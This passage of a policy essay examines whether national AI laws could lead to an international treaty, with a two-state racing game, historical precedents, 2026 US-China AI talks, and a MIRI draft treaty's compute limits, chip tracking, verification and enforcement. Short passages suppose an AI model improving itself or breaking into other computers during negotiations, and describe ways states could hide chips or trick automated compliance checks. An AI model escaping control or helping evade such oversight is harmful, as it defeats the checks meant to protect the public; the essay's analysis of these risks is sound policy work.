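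Delegating the details to an agency is faster. Congress could require developers to keep the risk of a catastrophe below some level and let CAISI choose the tests and thresholds, revising them as methods improve. This answers much of Ball's worry but makes capture more dangerous, because the agency could also loosen a standard without a vote. Congress could partly solve this by writing minimum requirements into the statute and letting the agency only add to them. It could also make the whole law expire after five years to force legislators to reconsider it, but the companies would then need only a deadlocked Senate to get rid of it.

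## How national law could lead to an international agreement

Because a national law cannot bind most foreign developers, many supporters of such laws hope they will also help bring about a treaty. Dickens (2025), in *Where I Am Donating in 2025*, writes that it would probably be easier to get the United States, China and the EU to agree on a treaty if each had its own AI regulations. He doesn't argue for this at length, and he admits that he has no idea how to make global regulation happen.

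National laws and a treaty could appear together without one causing the other. Three governments that had all regulated frontier AI would probably all be worried about it, and that worry alone might lead them to agree on a treaty. If worry is the main cause of a treaty, a federal law that passed only because Democrats accepted preemption of state laws in exchange would hardly bring one closer.

So far only the EU clearly meets Dickens's condition. The United States has state laws on frontier AI but no federal statute. Since August 2023 China has required companies that offer chatbots and similar services to the public to pass security assessments and register their algorithms. Those rules deal mainly with content the authorities consider harmful or politically dangerous, and barely address loss of control.

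### How a law at home could help abroad

A company that has to obey a costly rule wants its foreign rivals to obey it too, so a national law can lead an industry to lobby for a treaty. But the company could also lobby to repeal the rule, which is usually easier because it means persuading one government instead of several. American developers would also have little reason to spend money on getting a treaty if Dickens is right that they compete mostly with each other.

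Negotiators also need a text to start from. A statute that has worked for several years gives them definitions, thresholds and reporting procedures that lawyers have already tested. Negotiators could borrow from it as New York and Illinois borrowed from California's law.

National laws can also conflict, as they did over human cloning. Many countries had banned cloning babies by the early 2000s, and hardly any government defended it. France and Germany proposed a worldwide treaty in 2001. The United States and others insisted that it also ban cloning embryos for research, which British law allowed. The talks failed, and in 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration by 84 votes to 34. If Congress banned superintelligence while China only required companies to register their models, each government might likewise defend its own law.

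A domestic law can also build the capacity to monitor. International nuclear inspectors check each government's records of its own nuclear material, so a government without records would have little to show them. Green-Lowe's complaint that American officials have no list of the country's data centres therefore matters for a treaty too. This is probably the most dependable way for a national law to lead to an international agreement, because negotiators could use a register of data centres and chips whatever Congress's reason for creating it.

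Finally, legislators can order their government to negotiate. The Sanders-Casar bill would direct the American government to seek an international agreement, and Alex Sobel's bill would begin moving Britain towards leading talks on one. The American clause would have limited force because the Supreme Court wrote in 1936 that the president alone negotiates treaties, and presidents often treat such instructions as advice.

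The British Parliament can compel a prime minister to make a diplomatic request. In September 2019 it passed a law requiring Boris Johnson to ask the EU to postpone Britain's departure if he had no deal by a certain date. He sent the request unsigned, with a second letter arguing against any delay, and the EU granted the extension anyway. But Johnson could comply by sending one letter he disagreed with, while an AI treaty would require years of persuasion by ministers who believed in it.

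### The race between two states

Supporters also argue that restraint at home makes a country's offer to negotiate more credible. To see when that could matter, consider a simple game in which two states can each restrain their AI developers or let them race. The table gives the payoffs to the state choosing between the rows, and the payoffs are symmetric for the other state.

| | The rival restrains its developers | The rival races |
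|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 1 |

If its rival restrains its developers, a state gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraining its own. If the rival races, the state gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraining its developers. Racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, which game theorists call a dominant strategy. Both states therefore race and get 1 each, although they would each get 3 if both restrained their developers. Promising restraint doesn't help, because each state would gain by breaking its promise.

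Now lower the 4 to 2 for both states. Restraint becomes the better reply to a restrained rival, since 3 is more than 2, but racing is still the better reply to a racer. The right choice then depends on what each state expects. Let *q* be the probability that the rival restrains its developers. Restraint has an expected payoff of 3*q*, and racing has an expected payoff of 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. Restraint is better if

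3*q* > 1 + *q*, which means *q* > 1/2.

More generally, if *T* is the payoff from racing against a restrained rival, restraint is better when *q* is above 1/(4 − *T*). With *T* at 2.5, a state would need to be more than two-thirds confident that its rival will restrain itself. With *T* at 3 or more, restraint would not be better even if the state were certain of this.

A change in leaders' beliefs could lower the payoff of 4 for racing alone. A government that expects to control whatever its companies build sees a large military and economic prize in racing alone. Suppose its leaders came to think there was a 20 per cent chance of losing control, an outcome they valued at −6. The expected payoff would fall to 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 6 = 2. These leaders would also fear a catastrophe caused by a racing rival, so both numbers in the right-hand column should fall. If they fell by the same amount, the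 one-half threshold would not change.

A statute could have a similar effect. If American developers had to pass audits and respect growth limits, a president who wanted to abandon an agreement and race would first have to either persuade Congress to repeal the law or openly violate it. The advantage of racing would come later and be smaller, and China would have time to respond.

However, an American statute would lower the temptation to race only for the United States. If China could still get a payoff of 4 by racing against a restrained America, it would race, and the United States would do better to race as well. The game therefore supports Dickens's claim, which is about all three powers regulating, more than it supports the hope that others will follow an American example. An American law could still influence Chinese leaders by changing what they believe, because a government that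 accepts real losses to restrain its own leading companies gives better evidence of its fear than a president's speech.

Even if the temptation falls to 2 on both sides, each state will still race if it expects the other to. Talks and monitoring could help here. Suppose monitoring would expose a cheating rival early enough for the restrained state to limit its losses, raising its payoff from 0 to 0.5. The confidence each state needs that the other will hold back would then fall from one-half to one-third.

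The payoffs are invented, and real governments choose among many degrees of restraint over many years. Repeated choices can make cooperation easier, because a state that cheats one year can expect punishment the next. But the threat of punishment doesn't help if cheating successfully once would win the race permanently, as some people in both countries believe it would with superintelligence.

### Bribery and ozone

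The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act is the best precedent for companies wanting their rivals to face the same law. Congress passed it in 1977, after hundreds of American companies admitted to questionable payments abroad. The Act made it a crime for American companies to bribe foreign officials. Most of their competitors faced no such law, and some European countries let companies deduct foreign bribes from their taxable income. James Hines found in *Forbidden Payment* (1995) that American business activity declined after 1977 in countries where bribery was common.

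Companies first tried to get the law relaxed, and they partly succeeded when Congress amended it in a 1988 statute. But in the same statute, Congress called on the president to negotiate an agreement among members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention followed in 1997, with duties much like those in the American law.

This is encouraging for the theory, but the convention took twenty years to achieve. It also helped a good deal that corruption scandals in Europe in the early 1990s had made bribery harder to defend, and that the Clinton administration pushed for an agreement. China, the country that matters most for an AI treaty, never joined. The convention also didn't end the argument that the law puts American companies at a disadvantage. Trump paused enforcement of the law for that reason in February 2025, and the Justice Department resumed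 it that June under narrower guidelines.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which cut the production of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as CFCs, came faster. In 1977, Congress instructed the president to seek international agreements consistent with American rules. In 1978, American regulators banned most aerosol sprays containing CFCs.

At first, the domestic rules made an ozone treaty harder to reach. The United States and its allies proposed a worldwide ban on CFC aerosols, while the European Community proposed a cap on production capacity. Each side had already adopted the measure it proposed and wanted a treaty that would require changes mainly from the other. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, describes this stalemate in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991).

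The American industry then changed its position. In 1986 an alliance of companies that made or used CFCs came out in favour of international limits, as did DuPont, the largest producer. They feared that the government would otherwise impose further cuts on American companies alone. The threat of a new law seems to have helped more than the law already in force. DuPont also hoped to sell substitutes, and British scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985.

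Countries also had a much stronger incentive to cut CFCs than they have to leave an AI race. Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) cites official American estimates that cutting CFCs would bring the United States benefits tens of times greater than the costs, even if no other country took part. A country in that position can act without trusting others to do the same. A state that halts its own AI development gets much less protection by acting alone, because the catastrophe it fears could start abroad.

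### Kyoto and the politics of ratification

In July 1997, five months before governments met in Kyoto to agree on cuts in greenhouse gas emissions, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for the Byrd-Hagel resolution. It opposed any agreement that set new limits for rich countries without also setting them for developing ones such as China, or that would seriously harm the American economy. European governments' willingness to cut emissions did not persuade the senators. The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol but never submitted it to the Senate.

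The political scientist Robert Putnam explained in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) that a negotiator has to satisfy both foreign governments and the legislators, companies and voters at home who can block the deal. Putnam calls the set of all deals that would win approval at home a country's win-set. Two governments can make a lasting agreement only if their win-sets overlap.

Suppose a treaty's strictness could range from 0 to 10. The Senate would approve anything up to 3, but Chinese leaders would accept only 4 to 7, because a weaker treaty would do too little to restrain the American companies that are ahead of theirs. The two countries could not agree. If Congress then passed a national law with a strictness of 5, American companies would already be paying to meet most of the treaty's requirements, and senators might approve anything up to 5. Negotiators could then settle between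 4 and 5. But Congress could also narrow the range of treaties the Senate would approve, for example by forbidding foreign inspectors to enter American data centres.

When the Senate voted in 1997, the United States had no national limits on greenhouse gases, so Kyoto would have imposed the whole cost at once. The order was better in 2014, when the Environmental Protection Agency proposed limits on power plant emissions in June, before Barack Obama and Xi Jinping jointly announced national targets in November. Their announcement helped prepare the way for the Paris Agreement a year later. This is the closest precedent for an American rule helping to win a commitment from China. But because the American policy was not set by statute, it was easier to undo. The Supreme Court suspended the power plant rule in 2016, and Trump has withdrawn the United States from the Paris Agreement twice.

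An AI treaty would avoid the Senate's main objection to the Kyoto Protocol if it bound China as strictly as the United States. If the president submitted it as a formal treaty, it would still need the votes of 67 senators, including at least eleven Republicans in the new Senate. The president could instead ask both houses to approve the agreement as ordinary legislation, which would still usually need 60 votes in the Senate.

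### Rules that spread through a market

The EU can spread its rules without negotiating anything. In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), the law professor Anu Bradford explains that a company that wants to sell to the EU's roughly 450 million people must follow European rules. If making a separate version for Europe would cost too much, the company applies the rules everywhere. It then has a reason to ask its own government to impose the same rules on competitors that sell only at home.

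Frontier AI only partly fits this account. A developer trains a model once, so the risk assessment that European law requires covers the same model that Americans use. But the developer can withhold the model from Europe, as Meta said in 2024 it would do with a version of Llama. European rules don't reach models that companies use only internally in California or Beijing, and a Chinese company that sells mostly in China has little reason to care about those rules.

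Data protection laws have spread between countries without producing a common treaty. Brazil modelled its privacy law on the EU's, and China's 2021 law also borrowed from the EU's. Yet the EU, China and the United States have no common privacy treaty, partly because they disagree about how much access governments should have to people's data. The spread of European rules can widen what Putnam calls other countries' win-sets, the range of agreements they could ratify at home, but governments still have to negotiate the treaty.

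### Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials have started talking about AI risk without waiting for Congress. The two governments agreed to hold a new round of AI safety talks at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former officials think the talks would give the United States valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That gives even people with no interest in a treaty a reason to support talks.

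The US and China held their first dialogue on AI in September as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led it. Later that month, Trump and Xi met in Washington and formally set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", according to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). They also agreed to create a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

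Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other. For example, if an American company's AI agents hacked a Chinese hospital, Chinese officials would want to know whether the US government had ordered the attack. A quick and believable answer could prevent retaliation, but it would not stop the company from training a more capable model.

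On 10 November, Bessent described a broader agenda in which he expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Caixin, 2026) proposes that they also discuss what developers must do before they release a system. A national law would help in that discussion because American negotiators could describe duties that their own companies already had. At present they can describe only a voluntary accord and state laws, some of which the administration has tried to block.

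Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination on AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that the leaders promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough.

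The most specific result came the next day, when Bessent told CNBC that both presidents had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. The White House did publish a narrower understanding that Joe Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Without a text for the newer agreement, neither side can say exactly what counts as a major operation or as involvement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that unless governments define which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

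The United States and China confirmed that the next round of their AI dialogue would be on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. The dialogue is part of the trade negotiations, which gives it senior attention but also exposes it to trade disputes. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips through foreign data centres, and Chinese officials threatened countermeasures. China has suspended talks over a separate dispute before. In July 2024 it halted nuclear arms control talks with the United States because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

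### What each side says it wants

Trump has rejected the kind of agreement that treaty supporters want. "We oppose any form of globalist regulation," he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, according to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). In September he said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and was at least a year ahead of China. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he added, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported. These remarks fit a player in the two-state game who still sees a payoff of 4 in the table. But he also said in Shenzhen that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, which leaves room for narrow agreements about incidents or weapons.

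Before the September summit, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that China wanted the same. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* contrasts this claim with Xi's call that week to keep AI under human control. Xi's statement is closer to what safety advocates want, but it commits China to very little. A government can favour human control and still let its companies train ever more powerful models, as long as it believes people will still be able to control them.

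Chinese officials also want a different setting for negotiations. A foreign ministry spokesman said in September that China was willing to keep talking to the United States but wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). In 2025 Xi promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai, that could set rules for AI. Newsmax's *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade* (2025) describes the proposal as part of China's effort to present itself as an alternative to the United States.

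China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, has linked AI governance to technology controls. El Balad's *الصين* reports that he told the Security Council that countries should avoid defining national security too broadly or putting up technological barriers. This seems to be a complaint about American chip restrictions. China may therefore ask for better access to chips in return for accepting limits on AI, and American officials who think their lead depends on those restrictions would be very reluctant to agree.

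The UN has become more active. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) summarises a week in September when a UN-backed scientific panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling" and 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, declared that AI must stay under human control. António Guterres, the secretary-general, called for "responsible pacing", and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic urged the Security Council to support common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed these steps but wanted countries to adopt licensing and halt recursive self-improvement immediately.

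These discussions could produce definitions and build support, but they cannot bind the United States or China, the two leading AI powers, against their will. General Assembly resolutions on such matters are not binding, and both countries have a veto in the Security Council. In 2017 about 120 states adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and no nuclear-armed country has joined it. Worried countries without frontier AI developers could likewise adopt an AI treaty that the countries with those developers do not join.

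### Talks before statutes

The US and China began their dialogue before Congress had passed any frontier AI statute, so talks do not require a national statute. The two countries agreed to the talks two months before the Hugging Face breach, so the breach cannot have prompted them, although it probably made the incident channel more urgent. Both presidents wanted calmer relations and already met regularly about trade, which may explain the timing better than any AI law.

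A treaty that limits development may still require a statute. George Downs and two colleagues argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states keep many agreements because those agreements require little that the states would not have done anyway. The incident channel is one such agreement. It does not require anyone to give up a profitable model, so company lobbyists and senators have little reason to resist it. The same is largely true of the Council of Europe's AI convention, which the Biden administration signed in September 2024 without a federal AI law. The convention deals with human rights and democracy and does not limit how capable a model may be.

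A modest first agreement can lead to more. In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, American and Soviet negotiators agreed to set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow. In August their governments signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The two leaders had drawn the same lesson from a frightening crisis, and no national law against testing preceded the treaty. This suggests that shared worry can produce a treaty without national laws, though it also mattered that each side could detect the banned explosions from far away.

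### Giving up something to trade

Opponents of early restraint say a country weakens its negotiating position if it limits its own developers before others agree to do the same. The missile talks of the 1980s support this argument. In 1979 NATO decided to place new American missiles in Europe while offering to negotiate over them. The Soviet Union walked out of the talks when the missiles began to arrive in 1983, but in 1987 it agreed to destroy its own missiles of that type in exchange for the removal of the American ones. It would have had less reason to do so if NATO had cancelled the missiles in advance.

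Biological weapons are a more worrying example. Richard Nixon renounced them in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union, and both countries signed a treaty banning them in 1972. Nixon's decision may have made the treaty easier to get, but the Soviet Union then violated it by secretly building the largest biological weapons programme in history.

These cases are a good argument against an unconditional American halt, but a much weaker one against audits, incident reports and whistleblower protection, which would leave the United States with the same chips, data centres and leading companies to bargain with. A law requiring these measures might even help American negotiators, who could offer to exchange audit results and would know what they were asking China to accept.

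Congress could also make stricter limits conditional on other countries adopting similar ones. Shortly before the test ban treaty, John F. Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. A growth limit on AI could take effect when China adopted a comparable one, and lapse if inspectors found that China had broken its own limit. Conditional offers don't always attract partners. The EU promised to cut its emissions by 20 per cent by 2020, and by 30 per cent if other rich countries made comparable efforts. It never adopted the higher target, but it lost little by making the offer.

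Racing to build a bargaining chip is also more dangerous with AI than with missiles. If the fears behind the treaty are correct, a more capable model built for this purpose could improve itself or break into other computers during negotiations, which a missile in storage cannot do. The model could then cause the catastrophe that the treaty is supposed to prevent.

### Is a treaty likely?

National laws probably make a treaty more likely, mainly by building the capacity to monitor and by reducing the costs a treaty would add for companies. A federal law that doubled the chance of a treaty from 5 to 10 per cent would be very valuable, even though a treaty would still be unlikely.

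These precedents are only weak evidence that a national AI law would lead to a treaty. The bribery and ozone cases are well known because their treaties succeeded, and researchers looking for precedents seldom study national laws that led to nothing abroad. Both treaties also took a long time. If Congress passed a frontier AI law in 2027, governments would sign a treaty in 2036 if it followed as quickly as the Montreal Protocol followed the aerosol ban, or in 2047 at the pace of the bribery convention. AI developers may build superintelligence well before either date.

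Trump's opposition makes an agreement to limit development unlikely before January 2029 unless he changes his mind. He could, since he already speaks of bad elements in AI and has a working relationship with Xi, but an alarming incident seems more likely to persuade him than a statute he signed reluctantly. Dickens's claim is weakest on China. American advocates can lobby Congress for a law, but they have almost no influence over whether the Chinese government restrains its developers, and in the game, the United States has little reason to hold back for long if China does not.

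## What an international agreement would have to do

A treaty could lower the risk more than a national law because it could bind all the governments concerned. Scher and colleagues, the MIRI researchers who drafted a treaty against superintelligence, estimate that if only American developers paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but no other country did, they think someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

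An international agreement would have to cover every state able to build the most dangerous AI systems. Its members would have to notice a breach early enough to act. None of them should expect to gain by abandoning the limits and racing for superintelligence, which is called breaking out.

The timing can be written as a simple condition. Let *D* be the time the other members take to detect a breach, *R* the time they need to respond, and *B* the time the cheating state needs to build a dangerous system. The agreement works only if

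*D* + *R* < *B*.

Suppose a state needs nine months to build such a system. If other states take four months to notice, they have five months left to stop it. If the state had kept enough chips to finish in three months, the others would notice only after the system was built. Inspections shorten the time to detect a violation (*D*), agreed procedures shorten the time to respond (*R*), and limits on chips and research lengthen the time to build the system (*B*).

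### Limits on training

Article IV of the draft would ban training a new model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. People could keep using today's models, but a lower limit of 10²³ would apply to training them further, because companies could otherwise keep improving them.

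The top limit is very strict, at a hundredth of the threshold in California's law. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times as much computing as the limit allows for a model it released in December 2024. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

Other supporters of a treaty would set the limit much higher. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify a limit. *Building the Pause Button*, which PauseAI's founder helped write, would prohibit training above 10²⁵ operations. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would both prohibit training above 10²⁷ operations and require a licence from 10²⁵. The proposed limits therefore differ by a factor of a thousand, even among people who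 agree that superintelligence is too dangerous to build.

To see how the MIRI draft would classify a training run, suppose a company that makes hospital software owns 500 H100s. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that the draft uses as its unit of computing power, and each one can perform about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second in training. The company wants to train a new model for 20 days, or about 1.73 million seconds. The total is

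500 × 10¹⁵ × 1.73 million ≈ 8.6 × 10²³ operations.

This is just under the top limit, so the company would have to show the inspectors its code and data and wait for both to approve. If it instead spent the 20 days improving a model that existed before the treaty, the run would be illegal.

| Length of run on 500 H100s | Operations | New model | Existing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 9 × 10²¹ | No approval needed | No approval needed |
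| 2 days | 8.6 × 10²² | Approval needed | Approval needed |
| 20 days | 8.6 × 10²³ | Approval needed | Illegal |
| 30 days | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | Illegal | Illegal |

The company could also ask for an exemption. The treaty's technical staff could allow larger runs for medicine, self-driving cars and other uses they considered safe, unless the United States or China vetoed the decision.

### Keeping track of the chips

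Even for the five-hour run, the company would have to keep its chips in a facility its government had declared to the other members. Article V would apply this rule to any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. A cluster of 16 could reach 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴, so owners of exempt clusters could not realistically train a forbidden model.

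Governments would have 120 days to find and register all larger chip clusters and bring them into declared facilities. Big data centres could stay where they were and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger facility and use them remotely. Concentrating the chips makes them easier to watch, and easier for other governments to disable if a state breaks the agreement.

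Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to a declared facility. If they could not track a factory's output, the factory would have to stop making AI chips. The United States and China could cap worldwide production so that no member could build up a stockpile and then leave the agreement.

Most of the tracking would have to happen in Taiwan, which makes most advanced AI chips. China claims Taiwan as its own territory and would be unlikely to accept it as an equal party to a treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for nuclear material. Taiwan does not belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts international inspections through an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

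### Checking what the chips are doing

Counting chips and putting cameras in a data centre require no new technology. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) says inspectors could start doing both immediately. Finding out what the chips are computing is harder, because companies and armies don't want a rival's inspectors reading their code.

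In one method, the operator logs every job its chips run. Inspectors rerun a sample of these jobs in a data centre that both sides trust, and compare the results with the log. They then work out whether the chips had enough unexplained time for a forbidden run.

The log has to be nearly complete for this to work. At the rate in the hospital example, 10,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ operations in about 28 hours. To rule out one forbidden run in a month, inspectors would need to account for more than 96 per cent of the chips' time. With 100,000 chips, they would need to account for 99.6 per cent. An operator could also spread the run over several months, so the requirement is even higher. There is also no data centre yet that both governments trust.

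Another method limits the connections between chips. Chips training a model together have to exchange enormous amounts of data, while chips answering users' questions send out little more than text. Inspectors could allow fast connections only within small groups of chips, so the data centre could serve customers but not efficiently train a large model. Scher and Thiergart find this promising because it needs only small changes to existing equipment and no access to anyone's code. The method would stop working if researchers learned to train models with much less communication between chips, which is one reason the MIRI draft also restricts research.

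A chip could also carry a secure component that records the chip's work or blocks forbidden jobs. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that mechanisms able to resist a competent government would take two to five years to develop, and by late 2025 they knew of no significant progress. Scher and Thiergart think one design that could be fitted to existing chips would take less than two years to develop and test, but they say most of the methods they studied need years of research. Until such mechanisms are ready, governments would have to let foreign inspectors into data centres.

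If inspectors cannot tell what a group of chips is doing, the draft requires the operator to switch it off. Koopmanschap and Barten expect declared facilities to be controllable because this last resort is always available. They are probably right about the technology, but they did not set out to assess whether a government would shut down a data centre worth billions of dollars because a rival's inspectors were unsure. The draft also allows less intrusive inspections at military and intelligence sites. Neither country would be likely to sign without that exception, but a secret government project would be most dangerous at those sites.

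### Secret data centres

A common objection is that states would hide some of their chips. Koopmanschap and Barten agree that this is where an agreement would fail first. They cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect governments could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for.

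They conclude that governments could find most facilities with at least 10,000 H100s, or equivalent chips, if nobody was trying to hide them. Smaller facilities are much harder to find. If a state did try to hide its chips, other states could not rule out a secret facility with between 10,000 and 100,000 of them. Since 10,000 H100s could exceed the draft's top limit in little more than a day, the treaty could not guarantee that everyone was obeying it.

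An agreement could prevent superintelligence even if a secret project with 10,000 chips went undetected. Such a project would need almost four months to reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold for American frontier AI laws, and today's leading companies have far more computing power. It would also have to recruit skilled people without any of them reporting it. The 10,000-chip figure comes from a single analysis of public information, and intelligence agencies can probably detect smaller projects.

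Secret stocks of AI chips are most dangerous when the treaty begins. After that, a secret stock cannot grow if inspectors track every new chip, and it shrinks as its chips wear out, usually within a few years. A chip register would therefore be especially useful if governments started it before the treaty.

After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret nuclear weapons programme while the IAEA regularly inspected its declared facilities. The agency then wrote an additional agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access in the countries that accept it. An AI treaty would need such powers from the start, because if inspectors missed a secret project and a country got superintelligence first, nobody might be able to correct the mistake.

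### Limits on research

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better training methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. To offset three years of this progress, the limit on undeclared clusters would have to fall from 16 chips to less than one. The treaty's director could tighten the limits immediately for 30 days, and the United States and China could then make the change permanent, but no government could inspect every building that contains even one powerful chip.

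Critics are right that better algorithms would erode the compute limits in a treaty that restricts only chips. Article VIII tries to solve this by restricting research into better AI chips, more efficient training, and ways to train across scattered data centres. Research on particular applications, such as diagnosing disease or discovering drugs, would stay legal if it did not make AI more capable in general.

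Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, estimates that criminalising this research would cut the effort devoted to it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. If progress slowed to a tenth of its present speed, ten years under the treaty would bring as much improvement as one year does now. The limits would become two-thirds less effective over that decade, and governments could offset this by tightening them. But progress might not slow that much, because the researchers who continued illegally could be unusually talented, and one discovery can matter more than years of routine work.

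Governments would find these rules harder to check than limits on chips. Scher cites a finding that around half of the new methods in two leading models came from experiments that needed fewer than eight H100s. Researchers could run such experiments without breaking the 16-chip limit. But methods that work in a small test often fail in a large model. Testing them at scale would require a declared data centre, where inspectors would look for unfamiliar methods in the code.

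Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance or make cheating harder. Governments could quickly set up channels for whistleblowers, interview researchers, and require several employees at each company to sign statements that no forbidden work is going on. He thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would be best at finding secret projects. An American programme that rewards people for reporting financial crime has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A Chinese researcher who reported a secret state project would face much greater danger, so the MIRI draft provides for asylum for whistleblowers and their families.

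Automated checks are further from ready. An AI system could search a company's code for forbidden research without showing the code to foreign inspectors, but someone might trick it, and it might not be good enough. Software could also monitor what people ask existing models to do, but it would miss any model running on hidden chips.

Secret projects will become harder to detect as AI does more of the research, because fewer people will know about them and be able to report them. A project that would otherwise need a hundred engineers may need only a few people and a supply of chips. This is a good reason to reach an agreement before AI can do most AI research by itself.

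Scher warns that governments could abuse the powers needed to police research, using them for political repression or to suppress legitimate science. Scher and colleagues argue that letting a few people control a superintelligence would be a much greater threat to freedom. That is a reason to accept some surveillance, but governments should still narrow their powers and let courts review them.

### Outsiders and cheats

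Countries outside the treaty would find it hard to buy AI chips or the machines that make them. Members could sell chips to one another under supervision, so countries would benefit from joining. Outsiders could still rent computing power from monitored data centres, unless members decided to stop that too.

The draft AI treaty would at first give only the United States and China seats on its governing council, each with a veto. Many other countries might resent this. The Non-Proliferation Treaty caused similar resentment by letting five countries keep nuclear weapons while the others promised not to get any. The AI draft is fairer in one respect, because the two leading powers would accept the same limits as everyone else.

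The veto would make it hard to act against China or the United States. If American officials complained that a third country was hiding a data centre, that country would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the council then ordered an inspection, the country would have to give inspectors access within 24 hours. But if the site were in China, the council could order the inspection only if China agreed. Either China or the United States could also block a finding that it had broken the treaty.

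The Chemical Weapons Convention handles this better because a member can demand an inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the convention's council can stop it only by a three-quarters vote. But no member has ever used this right, so nobody knows whether a great power would comply.

If a state broke the agreement, the council could order closer monitoring, demand that it give up chips, or call for sanctions. Members could restrict trade, freeze assets, deny visas and appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, Article XII would let a member sabotage AI projects through cyberattacks, seize chips, or destroy data centres by military force. The member would have to state its reasons publicly and stop once the danger had passed, and it could not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government.

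Critics fear that attacking a country to stop it from training an AI model could start a war. Members would promise not to treat a justified attack as aggression, but a treaty cannot bind a country that never signed it. The UN Charter allows self-defence against an armed attack, and many governments would deny that training an AI model counts as one.

Force can also lead a country to hide more of its work. Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that this drove Iraq to begin the secret weapons programme that inspectors missed. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA. Bombing data centres might similarly destroy some chips and make the rest harder to find.

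War could also break out without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states will threaten to sabotage any rival that seems close to dominating the world through AI. An agreement at least gives a frightened government somewhere to complain and a chance to inspect before it attacks. This is a fair reply to the critics. But the threat of force is believable mainly against weaker countries, because an American president would be very reluctant to bomb China, a nuclear power, over a disputed training run.

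The treaty would therefore hold between the two leading powers only if both feared superintelligence. They could add a physical safeguard by installing switches that let each disable the other's AI chips, an option Scher and colleagues mention but leave out of their draft. This would make breaking the treaty less attractive without anyone having to bomb a data centre. But it would also let either country damage the other's economy in an unrelated dispute, so neither is likely to accept it soon.

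### Looser agreements and a halt to chip production

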